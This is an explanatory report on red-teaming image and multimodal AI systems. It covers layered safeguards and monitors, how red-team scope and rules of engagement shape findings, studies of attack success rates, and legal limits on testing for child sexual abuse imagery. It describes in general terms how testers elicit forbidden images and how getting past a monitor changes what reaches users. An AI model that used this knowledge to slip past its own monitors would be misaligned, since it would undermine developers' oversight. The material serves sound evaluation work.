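# Scope and coverage in red-teaming generative image and multimodal systems

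## How image and multimodal systems are built and red-teamed

A red team tries to make a system fail in order to find and report its failures. Red-teaming an AI model mostly means giving it inputs that might lead it to produce something its developer forbids. For an image generator, that might be a sexual image of a real person or a fake photograph of a political event. According to *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper by Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, every major developer of generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or sound) claimed by 2024 to red-team its models in some form.

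### The systems

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. An image editor changes a picture that the user supplies, according to an instruction. Many editors also accept a mask, which marks the part of the picture to change. A multimodal chat model holds a conversation and accepts more than one kind of data, typically text and images and sometimes audio or video. Some chat models answer only in text, while others pass image requests to a generator and show the result in the conversation, so a single product may do all of these jobs.

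Many generators turn a prompt into an image by diffusion. In training, a neural network receives captioned pictures with random noise added and learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the program converts the prompt into a list of numbers and fills a grid with random values. Guided by the prompt's numbers, the network estimates the noise in the grid, and the program subtracts part of it. They repeat these steps tens of times to produce the picture. Other generators build the picture as a sequence of small pieces, choosing each piece at random according to probabilities that the model computes. In both designs the randomness starts from a single number, the random seed, so changing the seed gives a different picture for the same prompt.

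A tester learns little about a prompt from one harmless picture. If a prompt produces a forbidden image on one seed in fifty, a single attempt will miss it 98 percent of the time.

### One request through the layers

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) distinguishes a model, the program that turns inputs into outputs, from a system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a chat interface. The public uses systems. A system can block most of the forbidden images its generator would readily produce, because other components check the inputs and outputs.

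OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes such an arrangement for the image tool in ChatGPT. (A system card is a developer's published account of how it built and tested a system.) Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks the tool to put the colleague on stage at a political rally. Before the request reaches the image generator, a language model checks it against OpenAI's policies. If it finds a violation, the tool refuses the request.

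A request that passes goes to the image generation system, where a second model acts as a monitor. It can interpret both text and pictures, and checks everything the generator is about to receive. The safeguards also analyze the uploaded picture and the instruction together for malicious edits. An ordinary portrait and a mild-sounding instruction can produce a deceptive or degrading picture, which a check on either one alone could miss. If nothing violates policy, the generator makes the picture. The monitor then examines the result before the user sees it, and blocks it if necessary.

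Some safeguards work after the fact. For biological misuse, OpenAI combines automated and human review of conversations, and it suspends some accounts that show a pattern of abuse. It also marks its images with C2PA metadata, an industry standard for recording a file's origin, and with SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. These marks help people recognise that an AI made an image, but they do not prevent harmful images from being made.

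Engineers call this layering defence-in-depth, which Bengio and colleagues define as several independent safeguards arranged so that if one fails, the others still prevent harm. Independence is the hardest part to achieve. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, the same monitor checks both the inputs and the finished picture, so a gap in what it has learned to recognise could weaken both checks, although the finished picture gives it new evidence.

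The layers also make test results harder to interpret. When OpenAI ran prompts designed to produce violations through the whole system, it sorted the results into safe pictures, unsafe pictures that the safeguards blocked, and unsafe pictures that reached the user, which made up a little over 1 percent. The results varied by harm category, with most prompts for sexual content ending in a block and most prompts for political content ending in an acceptable picture. A tester who records only that no forbidden image appeared cannot tell these two outcomes apart, and the two outcomes may change very differently when the developer modifies the generator or the monitor.

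### From war games to prompts

The "red" in red-teaming comes from military exercises. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, an early nineteenth-century tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Defense Department set up formal red teams, and an Army school at Fort Leavenworth began teaching officers to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans. In this tradition a red team may criticise a plan before there is anything built to attack.

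Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. In the 1990s "tiger teams" of hired specialists did similar work for other organisations. In June 1997 the agency itself acted as the red team in a Defense Department exercise that included mock cyberattacks. The meaning in this field is fairly settled. People with offensive hacking skills try to get unauthorised access to a specific target, as CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* explains. (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.)

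AI red teams existed several years before the current generative models, but few people outside the military and computer security knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. By then, "AI red-teaming" usually meant typing prompts into a language model. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* (2023) objects that this is more like stress testing than cyber red-teaming, and that a definition built on prompts leaves out systems that are not language models. The objection is fairly strong for image systems, where an uploaded photograph or a mask can matter as much as the words.

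Official definitions of AI red-teaming differ. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, described it as a structured effort to find flaws, often in collaboration with the developer. *AI Red Teaming*, published in 2024 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines it as third-party safety and security evaluation, which would exclude a company's in-house red team.

### Benchmarks, audits and penetration tests

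A benchmark gives every model the same predetermined prompts, usually with automatic scoring, so that observers can compare them. Ofcom gives the example of a safety test by the industry group ML Commons, with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. Red teamers write prompts for one particular system and change them as results come in. This lets them investigate unexpected results, which a benchmark cannot do, but the results of two exercises are hard to compare. OpenAI's published evaluation falls between the two. It uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts, which the company ran on both the new models and the previous version.

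An audit checks whether a system or organisation meets criteria set beforehand. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, cite a warning from the older security literature that red-teaming "is not an audit". People who think they are being audited may share less about possible weaknesses, and red-teaming depends on that information.

In a penetration test, authorised experts simulate cyberattacks on a computer system to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Red-teaming is similar, but according to Feffer and colleagues, a red team begins by modelling an adversary and then maps the vulnerabilities that adversary could use. Another difference, in ordinary corporate practice, is that defenders know about a penetration test in advance but may not know about a red-team exercise. These distinctions are less clear for generative AI. *Organization Matters* (2025),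 a study of red-teaming inside companies, lists security testing, algorithm audits and content moderation among the activities called red-teaming.

### Ofcom's account of testing for harmful content

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media and search services to assess the risk that their users will encounter illegal content or content harmful to children. To find out whether red-teaming could help, Ofcom interviewed experts and firms, reviewed the literature and took part in exercises. Its paper is research and not formal guidance.

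Ofcom describes red-teaming as a four-step process. A firm assembles a team and sets objectives, the team writes and enters attack prompts, the team analyses which prompts produced harmful content, and the firm acts on the findings and may publish them. The objectives may be open-ended, to find unexpected risks, or may target one kind of harm. The team may imitate an ordinary user who comes across harmful content by accident, a bad actor who seeks it, or someone trying to get past a filter. When Snap, the company behind Snapchat, tested its generative features, it paid outside hackers for each vulnerability they found. It first gave them about a hundred descriptions of images to try to generate, all drawn from its own content rules.

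The paper works through an invented case in which a social media service popular with children plans to add a chatbot that produces text and images. The service tests the chatbot for content about eating disorders. Its team writes prompts by hand, uses a language model to expand them to 10,000, and sorts the outputs with automatic classifiers. It then computes an attack success rate, the share of all prompts that led the chatbot to produce the harmful content. Ofcom estimated that testing this one product for this one kind of harm would take 143 person-days of staff effort.

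Ofcom considers image models easier to test than video or audio models because a reviewer can take in a picture as one unit, while video and audio outputs last for minutes. Testing is harder when users can upload images, since the team then needs a more elaborate set of attacks. The tools for sorting outputs also make mistakes, and one developer told Ofcom that its classifiers had flagged pictures of belly buttons as sexual. A team with a list of tests to get through often can't spend hours on one attempt, as a determined attacker may.

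### What reviews of practice found

The 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues is now dated, but it shaped much of the later discussion. They examined 104 research papers and six public exercises, which tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and the various models at DEF CON. They found no consensus on the scope of red-teaming, its structure or the criteria for judging it. They relied on what companies chose to disclose, so the companies' actual practice may have been better than it looked.

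Time and staffing affected what the exercises found. Crowdworkers and conference participants had about 30 to 50 minutes for a task, and they tended to stay with harms that were easy to provoke. Harms that take more work to elicit may have gone untested. Only half of the exercises led to public examples of harmful output, and there was no standard for what a report should contain. All six found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Ofcom reported a partial exception outside this sample, where OpenAI limited the release of Voice Engine, which produces synthetic speech, after small-scale tests showed a high risk of misuse. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". They still thought it worth doing because each exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

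Majumdar and colleagues (2025) argue that AI red-teaming has narrowed to flaws in individual models and neglects the software, users and institutions around them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compares 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on cyber red teams. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, the preparation before testing starts, and none of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. Teams may have carried out stages that their papers left out. Sinha and colleagues propose testing whole systems under formal rules of engagement, which still suits a product like ChatGPT Images, where an attacker can target any layer or the software between layers. Some researchers object that AI differs too much from ordinary software to borrow its procedures. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers take the easiest path, whatever kind of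 component it runs through.

The newest review, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), examines what testers are told to do. It covers 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, whose instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. Their scope ranged from any bad behaviour to a single named risk, and their guidance on harm ranged from no definition to criteria for many categories. Time limits ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. In simulated attacks on language models, changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. These figures come from text, three kinds of harm and one automated judge, so they may not carry over to images. The paper's more general conclusion, that an exercise "cannot certify the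 absence of harms it never prescribed", does not depend on the exact figures.

The choice of tools has a similar effect. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* uses the analogy of a bank that hires a red team. Lockpicks help a tester get through a door, but look suspicious on one trying to talk past the staff. If the tools do not match the bank's real security priorities, the test may give the bank a false sense of security.

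OpenAI says its results apply only to a fixed set of adversarial prompts and to the models and safeguards as the company configured them for the test. The public will enter other prompts, upload other images and get other random seeds. This raises the question of what anyone can conclude about untested inputs from the failures a team observed.

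## Scope and rules of engagement

The conclusions a red-team test can support depend first on its scope, which is the set of systems, channels, input classes and harm categories that the testers had permission and instructions to test. A channel is a route by which input reaches the system, such as typed text or an uploaded photograph. An input class is a family of inputs that share a channel and a way of causing failure, such as photographs that contain written words. A harm category is a named kind of forbidden output, such as sexual imagery of real people.

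Permission alone does not put something in scope, because testers who are allowed to try audio but not instructed to will probably spend their time on something else.

A threat model describes who might use or attack the system, and with what aims, knowledge and resources. The rules of engagement are an agreed document that sets out what testers may do, to which systems, with what access and for how long, and when they must stop. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions* separates scope, which covers what testers test, from the rules of engagement, which cover how they test it. In practice, the written rules usually include the scope.

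Suppose a developer worries that office workers will use its image editor to humiliate colleagues. The threat model is a person with a phone, a few photographs of a colleague, a free evening and no technical skill. The scope is the phone app, with uploaded photographs and typed instructions, and the harm categories are sexual and degrading pictures. Under the rules of engagement, testers use only photographs of adult volunteers, work for two weeks from marked accounts, and delete the pictures afterwards. Another team could keep this scope but assume a skilled attacker with automated software and a month to work. If the first team finds nothing, that is weak evidence that the skilled attacker would also fail.

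The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit, also separates scope from threat modelling, and its guide to red-teaming generative AI gives each its own chapter (OWASP, 2025). In the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, teams define objectives and scope before they identify threats. A team that works in this order should revisit the scope once it has a threat model, because the scope may omit the channel that its most likely attacker would use.

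### What the rules fix in a penetration test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) provides a template for rules of engagement in tests of ordinary computer networks. An organisation's assessment plan may already contain much of the same information, but the rules of engagement also authorise acts that the organisation usually prohibits, such as breaking into its computers. For an image generator, they would authorise requests for pictures that the terms of use forbid.

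The rules-of-engagement document lists the target systems, by network address where possible, and an "exclude list" of systems that testers must leave alone. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a payroll database that is too important to risk. If another company owns part of the network, that company usually has to consent in writing too. Its consent may also be needed if an image product sends requests to another company's model.

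The rules then separate permitted actions from forbidden ones. For example, they state whether testers may create or change files on the target, and what must happen to those files afterwards. Recent instructions from the AI security company Gray Swan, which Feffer and colleagues reproduce in their 2026 review, let professional testers do almost anything except destructive acts such as deleting data, though testers could still document that a destructive act was feasible. They had to pause and ask if an action seemed more likely to cause harm than provide value.

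A separate entry on access covers where the testers work from, which areas they may not enter, and whether they have ordinary user or administrator privileges.

The template limits time by dates, milestones and working hours. Hours are a reasonable measure of human effort, but an automated attacker can send thousands of requests in an hour, so its limit is usually a number of queries. One common automated method that Feffer and colleagues reviewed stops after 20 queries per attack, while some others continue until they succeed or stop improving. Among exercises with human testers, one capped each message at thirty words, and a competition gave no points to attacks that took too many turns of conversation.

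The budget also has to fit the scope. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard describes a customer who pays $100,000 for tests of a hundred network addresses, and warns that the price of $1,000 per address works only at that volume. Similarly, cutting ten harm categories to one probably won't cut the cost by nine tenths, because the testers still have to learn the product.

Data handling covers how testers collect, store, send and destroy their results. Scarfone and colleagues treat all results as sensitive because details of a system's weaknesses would give an adversary a "blueprint and roadmap" for attacking it. Image tests add another danger because a degrading picture of a real person can hurt that person if it leaks, even after the developer has fixed the flaw that produced it.

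Stop conditions specify when the team halts, whom it calls and who can authorise a restart. In a network test, the team usually stops because the testing has damaged something or a real intruder has appeared. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that testers leave the affected systems alone until the organisation has dealt with the incident. People red-teaming generative AI may also need to stop because the material is distressing. Feffer and colleagues read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm while they reviewed model outputs, and Majumdar and colleagues warn that such work can cause psychological harm. Rules for an image test can let any reviewer stop without giving a reason.

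The last part, on disclosure, specifies who receives reports, how often, and what they contain. Lawyers may require outside testers to sign non-disclosure agreements. Finally, the leader of the test team and the organisation's senior managers sign the document.

Scarfone and colleagues describe two ways administrators can spoil a test even when everyone follows the rules. Some tighten their settings before the test and restore the old ones afterwards. Others fix each weakness as soon as the testers find it and ask for an immediate retest. The developer of an image system could change a filter in an afternoon, and results from before and after the change would come from different systems. The rules should prohibit changes to the version and settings during the test, or at least require a record of every change.

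### Harms, languages and input classes

A list of in-scope addresses narrows a network test considerably, but it narrows a test of a learned system much less, because such a system's behaviour comes mostly from training on data. An image generator, for example, may have only one text box, but it accepts any sentence in any language.

What counts as a failure is also less clear than in penetration testing, where a tester either gains unauthorised access or does not, and both sides can usually agree which. Whether a picture counts as a failure depends on the developer's policy. Testers who have no list of forbidden outputs must write their own, and two teams may write different ones. Majumdar and colleagues want the people responsible for a system to state, before anyone builds it, what they cannot allow it to do.

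The newest general guide is OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on October 20. It covers models, applications, AI agents and multimodal interfaces, and divides an exercise into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the draft released for public comment in July. In that draft, teams agree on objectives and rules of engagement during planning. They later map every point where someone can reach or influence the system, then use the map and lists of known threats to make a test plan. In the exploitation phase, they sort attacks by the kind of harm targeted, and include attacks hidden in images and audio.

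The scope for an image system should name input classes as well as products. "The image editor" is too vague an entry, because a team could type a thousand instructions into the editor, never upload a photograph, and truthfully report that it had tested it.

Most exercises with human testers name the harms they target. Feffer and colleagues list 21 that targeted specific categories and five that left the choice open. A category is easier to test when people agree on what belongs in it. *Organization Matters* describes a proposal to sort threat models by whether their risks are well defined. Sexual imagery of a real person is fairly well defined compared with a demeaning stereotype. A scope statement that covers a category like stereotypes needs examples of what does and does not count.

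The scope needs a separate entry for languages because, as Majumdar and colleagues note, most testing is in English. Knowing the language may not be enough. In one exercise at KAIST, a South Korean university, participants tried to make chatbots repeat stereotypes about the country's provincial universities. The organisers recruited people who had experienced Korean stereotypes themselves. An outsider might have missed the insult in the same answers. The same problem arises in pictures with gestures, clothing and symbols that are offensive in one place and ordinary in another.

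Clients sometimes set the scope of testing. Two of the 17 practitioners in China interviewed for *Organization Matters* said their scope depended on what a client or their own organisation needed. One such job covered only whether a client's social media bot would spread misinformation. Twelve of the interviewees worked on text models, eight on image models, and only two each on video and audio.

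Automated attackers complicate the rules of engagement. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for people tend to set limits, while instructions for AI attackers commonly tell them to ignore legal and ethical constraints because they might otherwise refuse. Telling an attacker to ignore all rules conflicts with telling it which systems to leave alone. It is safer to enforce the limits in the software around the attacker, for example by letting it connect only to the target.

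### What testers can see

Scarfone and colleagues distinguish software tests by how much the testers know. White-box testers read the source code, while black-box testers run the finished program without seeing the code. Many tests combine the two. In a learned system, the source code matters less than the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so white-box access usually means access to the weights.

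A developer can also grant an intermediate level of access. It might let testers fix the random seed, read a log of which safeguard stopped each request, or send prompts to the generator with the safeguards off.

Outside testers can often only submit inputs and look at the outputs. This is enough to prove that a failure exists, but not to establish how robust the system is. Suppose that products A and B each deliver one forbidden picture per hundred adversarial prompts. Product A's generator makes two forbidden pictures and its monitor stops one, while product B's generator makes sixty and its monitor stops fifty-nine. If someone then finds a way past both monitors, product A will deliver two forbidden pictures per hundred prompts and product B will deliver sixty. Testers who saw only the delivered pictures would have given the two products the same score, but testers who also had a log of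 each monitor's decisions would have seen the difference.

Testers who have a model's weights can also use its internal calculations to search for inputs that make it comply, or alter those calculations directly. Such a search that finds nothing is better evidence than the same number of failed guesses, although it can still miss things.

The strongest claims about a system need black-box tests of the complete product as well as white-box access. Scarfone and colleagues point out that testers who read only the source code cannot detect faults in the connections between components, or mistakes made when installing the program. For example, an image app might send its monitor typed instructions but not uploaded photographs. Testers who studied only the generator's weights could miss this fault.

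A developer can reply that deeper access is itself a security risk. Anyone who copies the weights can run the generator without safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Details of the filters would also help attackers. Each additional person with access adds an account that a thief could steal.

The reply is a convincing reason not to send weights to outsiders, but a less convincing reason to refuse every kind of access beyond the public product. Testers can work on the developer's own machines, where they can query the generator without its safeguards but cannot download it. Scarfone and colleagues already recommend isolated storage, encryption and restricted access for the results of ordinary security tests. If the precautions include a strict non-disclosure agreement, testers may be unable to publish the evidence for their conclusions, and readers then have to take those conclusions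 on trust.

Some researchers cannot get permission even to send queries. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to test their closed models, received no answer, and did not test them. They had authorised access to one proprietary model family, but their main results come from five open-weight models, which anyone can download. Contracts and laws that forbid some tests can also narrow the scope of testing.

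### How instructions change the results

Feffer and colleagues' study from November 2026 provides the most direct evidence on how much scope and instructions matter. It reviews 228 exercises and methods along thirteen dimensions. Three concern scope: how narrowly the instructions name a risk, how they define harm, and which system and interface they cover. Permitted activities, limits on time or queries, and the required form of reports are rules of engagement. The remaining dimensions are length, examples, the expertise required, each tester's role, the method of evaluation, whether testers work at the same time, and incentives. Pay ranged from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for ten hours of expert work. Two exercises that look for the same harm in the same system may give testers almost entirely different instructions.

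To measure the effect, the researchers took real instructions from five exercises run by Anthropic, Meta, KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each one to target autonomy harm (loss of control over one's own decisions, identity or work), physical harm or psychological harm, at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named physical harm in general, the middle version named loss of life, and the most specific added instructions for making a particular poison. This produced 45 sets of instructions, one for each combination of exercise, harm and level of detail.

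An attacker model produced 100 prompts from each set and refined them with an established automated method. The researchers sent all of them to five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attacks, and had 20,812 responses left after discarding faulty ones. Another model scored each response on a ten-point scale, and a score of six or more counted as a success. The attacks and responses were all text.

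| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Risk named broadly | 18.3% |
| Risk named more narrowly | 16.1% |
| Narrow risk plus a specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

The rates for the three levels of detail hide differences between harms. As the instructions became more specific, success fell from 19.2 to 15.3 percent for autonomy harm and from 14.6 to 12.5 percent for physical harm. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7 to 16.0 percent and then rose to 22.7 percent. Against one target, GLM-5.2, 13.9 percent of attacks from broad instructions about physical harm succeeded, compared with only about 5 percent from more specific instructions. The researchers think naming a severe harm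 triggered refusals.

The levels differed in subject as well as in how precisely they were worded, which may explain part of the effect. Under autonomy harm, for example, the narrower version concerned the loss of intellectual property.

The researchers assigned the harms and levels of detail experimentally, but the evidence on length, examples and definitions is observational. They did not test the same instructions with and without examples. Two of the five original templates had examples and two had definitions, so each comparison is between two templates and three others that also differ in other ways. Meta's template, one of the two with definitions, also told testers to avoid openly offensive words and to keep messages under about thirty words. Those restrictions might explain its lower success. The effect of length is also unclear, because long instructions did best in the raw figures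 but short ones did best after the researchers adjusted for the other properties.

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On average, the harm shifts these odds by a factor of 1.24 and the target model shifts them by a factor of 1.31, which would raise a success rate of 17 percent to about 20 and 21 percent, respectively. These estimates rest on only three harms and five models, so the difference between them should not be given much weight. The main patterns appeared again when the researchers used a proprietary frontier model as the attacker, which raised success rates overall, and as the target, which lowered them.

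Feffer and colleagues conclude that a success rate is "uninterpretable" without the instructions that produced it. That seems right for comparisons between exercises, and attack success rates have other problems as well. It doesn't apply to individual failures, which a developer can understand and fix without knowing what the testers were told to look for. Where publishing the exact instructions would help attackers, Feffer and colleagues suggest describing them along the thirteen dimensions.

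### A scope statement for an imaginary image editor

The statement below is for outside testers of a fictional image editor. A line with an entry in the right-hand column limits what the testers may later claim.

| Item | What the parties agree | Limit on later claims |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find pictures that violate the developer's content policy before release. | |
| Target | The editor's website, build 4.2, with all safeguards on. The developer changes nothing during the test. | Nothing about later builds or other settings. |
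| Exclude list | The phone app, the developer interface and the payment system. | Nothing about these. |
| Threat model | An adult with a free account, ordinary computer skills and a few hours to spare. | Nothing about skilled or automated attackers. |
| Channels | Typed instructions, one uploaded photograph and an edit mask. | Nothing about edits that combine several photographs. |
| Input classes | Plain requests, reworded requests and photographs that contain writing. | Nothing about other input classes. |
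| Harm categories | Sexual pictures of real adults, graphic violence and fake news photographs. | Nothing about other harms, including sexual imagery of minors, which the law forbids testers to make. |
| Languages | English, Spanish and Hindi. | Nothing about other languages. |
| Access | Ordinary accounts and a log of which safeguard stopped each request. No weights. | Nothing about what the generator would do without safeguards that act before it. |
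| Permitted photographs | Only photographs of adult volunteers who have consented. | Results may not hold for famous faces. |
| Forbidden actions | Testers do not publish outputs, attack the servers or enter other users' accounts. | Nothing about the security of servers or accounts. |
| Account enforcement | The developer does not suspend test accounts. | Nothing about how well suspensions stop abuse. |
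| Budget | Six testers, ten working days and 5,400 edits, divided equally among the combinations of harm, language and input class. | Rare failures may have escaped. |
| Judging | Two reviewers apply written criteria. A third settles disagreements. | All counts depend on these criteria. |
| Stop conditions | Testers stop and call the developer if a picture appears to sexualise a minor or expose another user's data. Any reviewer may stop at any time. A named manager approves a restart in writing. | The report must list any combinations left unfinished. |
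| Data handling | Testers encrypt all pictures and delete them after 90 days. | Nobody can re-examine the pictures after that. |
| Disclosure | Testers report severe failures within a day. After 60 days they may publish this statement, the criteria and the results, but not the prompts. | Readers cannot repeat the attacks. |
| Signatures | The leader of the test team and the developer's head of safety sign. | |

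Three harms, three languages and three input classes make 27 combinations, so the budget allows 200 edits for each. If a combination fails on one edit in a thousand, 200 independent edits will miss the failure about 82 percent of the time.

If the testers found nothing, they could report that they made 5,400 edits on build 4.2, in three languages and under the stated conditions, and that no delivered picture met the written criteria for the three harms. This would not establish that the editor never produces sexual pictures of real people.

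## Legal and contractual limits on testing

The hypothetical scope statement excludes sexual imagery of minors because the law forbids testers to make it. Specialists call this imagery child sexual abuse material (CSAM), whether it is AI-generated or records real abuse. CSAM is probably the worst thing an image generator can produce, and red teams can learn less about it than about any other harm.

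A red team normally tests whether a generator will make a forbidden picture by asking for one. With CSAM, a successful test could itself be a crime, because the testers would have made the image and the developer's servers would hold a copy. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation without Generation* that even a failed attempt to generate CSAM is unlawful in the United States and some other jurisdictions, whatever the reason for it. Testers therefore cannot send such requests and count the refusals.

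A developer can measure how often its generator produces forbidden images of graphic violence and how often its monitor stops them. It cannot measure either rate for CSAM, so it cannot tell whether an update has made things worse. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledges that, under the law as it stood, developers could not find out when their safeguards fail or check that a fix works.

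The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), received 4,700 reports of AI-generated CSAM in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a press release from July 2026, puts the 2025 figure above 1.5 million. Companies must also report illegal material they find in their own tests and training data, so these figures include more than what users made.

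### United States law

Federal law treats an AI-generated sexual image of a recognisable real child as child pornography. If no real child appears, prosecutors can use section 1466A of the federal criminal code, which covers obscene images of child sexual abuse. Obscenity is a narrow legal category of sexual material that the First Amendment generally does not protect.

A jury convicted a man named Seaton of receiving obscene anime images. He argued that section 1466A was unconstitutional in his case because the images showed no real children. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed and held that obscene images have no protection, whether the children are real or fictional (opinion in a US Supreme Court filing, 2026). In June 2026, according to the US Department of Justice, a jury in Springfield convicted another man, who had used an AI image website to depict female celebrities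 as abused minors.

A more recent decision, which seems at first to give testers more legal room, concerns Steven Anderegg of Wisconsin, who used the open-weight generator Stable Diffusion to make thousands of realistic sexual images of young children. On August 25, 2026, the Seventh Circuit held that the government could not prosecute him for possessing obscene images of this kind in his home. According to LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the court thought two Supreme Court precedents settled the question. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects the private possession of obscene material at home, and *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) struck down a ban on virtual child pornography.

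The ruling gives a company's red team almost no legal protection. It covers only possession in a private home, while red teams usually work on company machines, and prosecutors had also charged Anderegg with producing and distributing images. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* adds that the images must not depict a particular child, which a tester could not guarantee before seeing the picture. The decision binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and it may not last. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive in Britain* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) reports that Judge John Z. Lee, who wrote it, invited the Supreme Court to revisit the precedents.

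None of these defendants was a safety tester, and a prosecutor might well decline to charge someone who was. But a developer's lawyers can hardly rely on that possibility when approving a test programme.

### United Kingdom law and authorised testers

Gullon-Scott argues that the American ruling would not hold in Britain, which has no real counterpart to the First Amendment. The Protection of Children Act 1978 criminalises making an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" (an image that looks like a photograph) of a child. Possession is a separate offence, and a later statute covers drawings and other images that do not look like photographs.

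In November 2025 the UK government proposed to let some organisations test whether AI models can generate CSAM. The Home Office replaced a narrower power in the Crime and Policing Bill, which authorised investigations of software for making CSAM, with one that also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. Its announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. Some campaigners thought the government still needed to do more, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

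The bill became law on April 29, 2026, as the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State create defences for authorised people who test whether a technology can make prohibited material or was built or adapted to do so. Section 112 lists the offences that these defences may cover, including making and possessing indecent images of children.

Both sections came into force on June 29, 2026, but they only allow the minister to make regulations. Testers have no defence under them until the minister makes those regulations and both Houses of Parliament approve them. The government does not seem to have published any by early December 2026, so a developer that tried to generate CSAM in Britain today would run the same legal risk as before.

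Under the Act, the regulations could allow the minister to attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover costs. They could also create a new offence of breaking a condition, punishable by at most a fine. In the House of Lords, a minister promised "rigorous oversight" and mandatory safeguards, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The Home Office left the details to regulations because AI changes quickly and the list of suitable testers may change with it. Developers therefore cannot yet know who will qualify, how many images a tester may make, or how much of the result anyone may publish.

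Two other provisions matter for testing. Section 72, which was not yet in force in late August 2026, will make it a crime to make, possess or supply software made or adapted to create CSAM, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. Section 99, which is in force, makes it a crime to make or supply generators of fake intimate images. A developer has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using its product to make such images without the subject's consent. Records of careful red-teaming might help prove this, so the section gives developers a reason to run lawful tests with adult volunteers.

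### Testing abilities and filters separately

Until someone can test directly, developers must rely on indirect evidence. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), guidance from an industry group, recommends using lawful substitutes where teams may not test directly. It advises teams to consult child-safety and legal experts about what they may lawfully test, and acknowledges that the law limits what such tests can reveal.

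One substitute is to test separately whether a model draws everyday pictures of children and whether it produces adult nudity. Image generators can combine ideas that never appeared together in their training pictures, so a model with both abilities may be able to produce CSAM. The tests do not show how often it would do so or whether the safeguards would stop it. A model that cannot make sexual images at all probably cannot make sexual images of children.

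Even these tests may return a figure who looks underage when the request was for an adult. The Tech Coalition advises companies to set up procedures for this in advance. Companies must report illegal material to NCMEC or the relevant authority, and the group has written a standard template for such reports. With it, companies can tell investigators that the picture came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim, which helps investigators decide which reports are urgent.

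The group also warns against judging companies by the number of failures they report. Five hundred harmful outputs in a thousand attempts is a much higher failure rate than five hundred in ten million, and a count can rise because a team has become better at finding failures. If the public punishes high counts, companies have a reason to test less. The warning is fair, though the group's members are the companies that would be judged, and it does not justify withholding the number of attempts.

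A second substitute is to test the components that are supposed to block CSAM. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* describes two kinds. Hash matching compares a short digital fingerprint of each picture with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images. A newly generated picture is usually not on any list, so developers also need classifiers, programs that estimate whether an unfamiliar picture is CSAM.

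A developer can measure a classifier's false alarms on lawful pictures such as family photographs. Measuring how many abuse images it misses requires abuse images, so an organisation with legal authority to hold them must run that part of the test. That organisation's collection may differ from what a new generator would produce, so a classifier that does well on photographs of real abuse might do worse on AI images with an unusual style.

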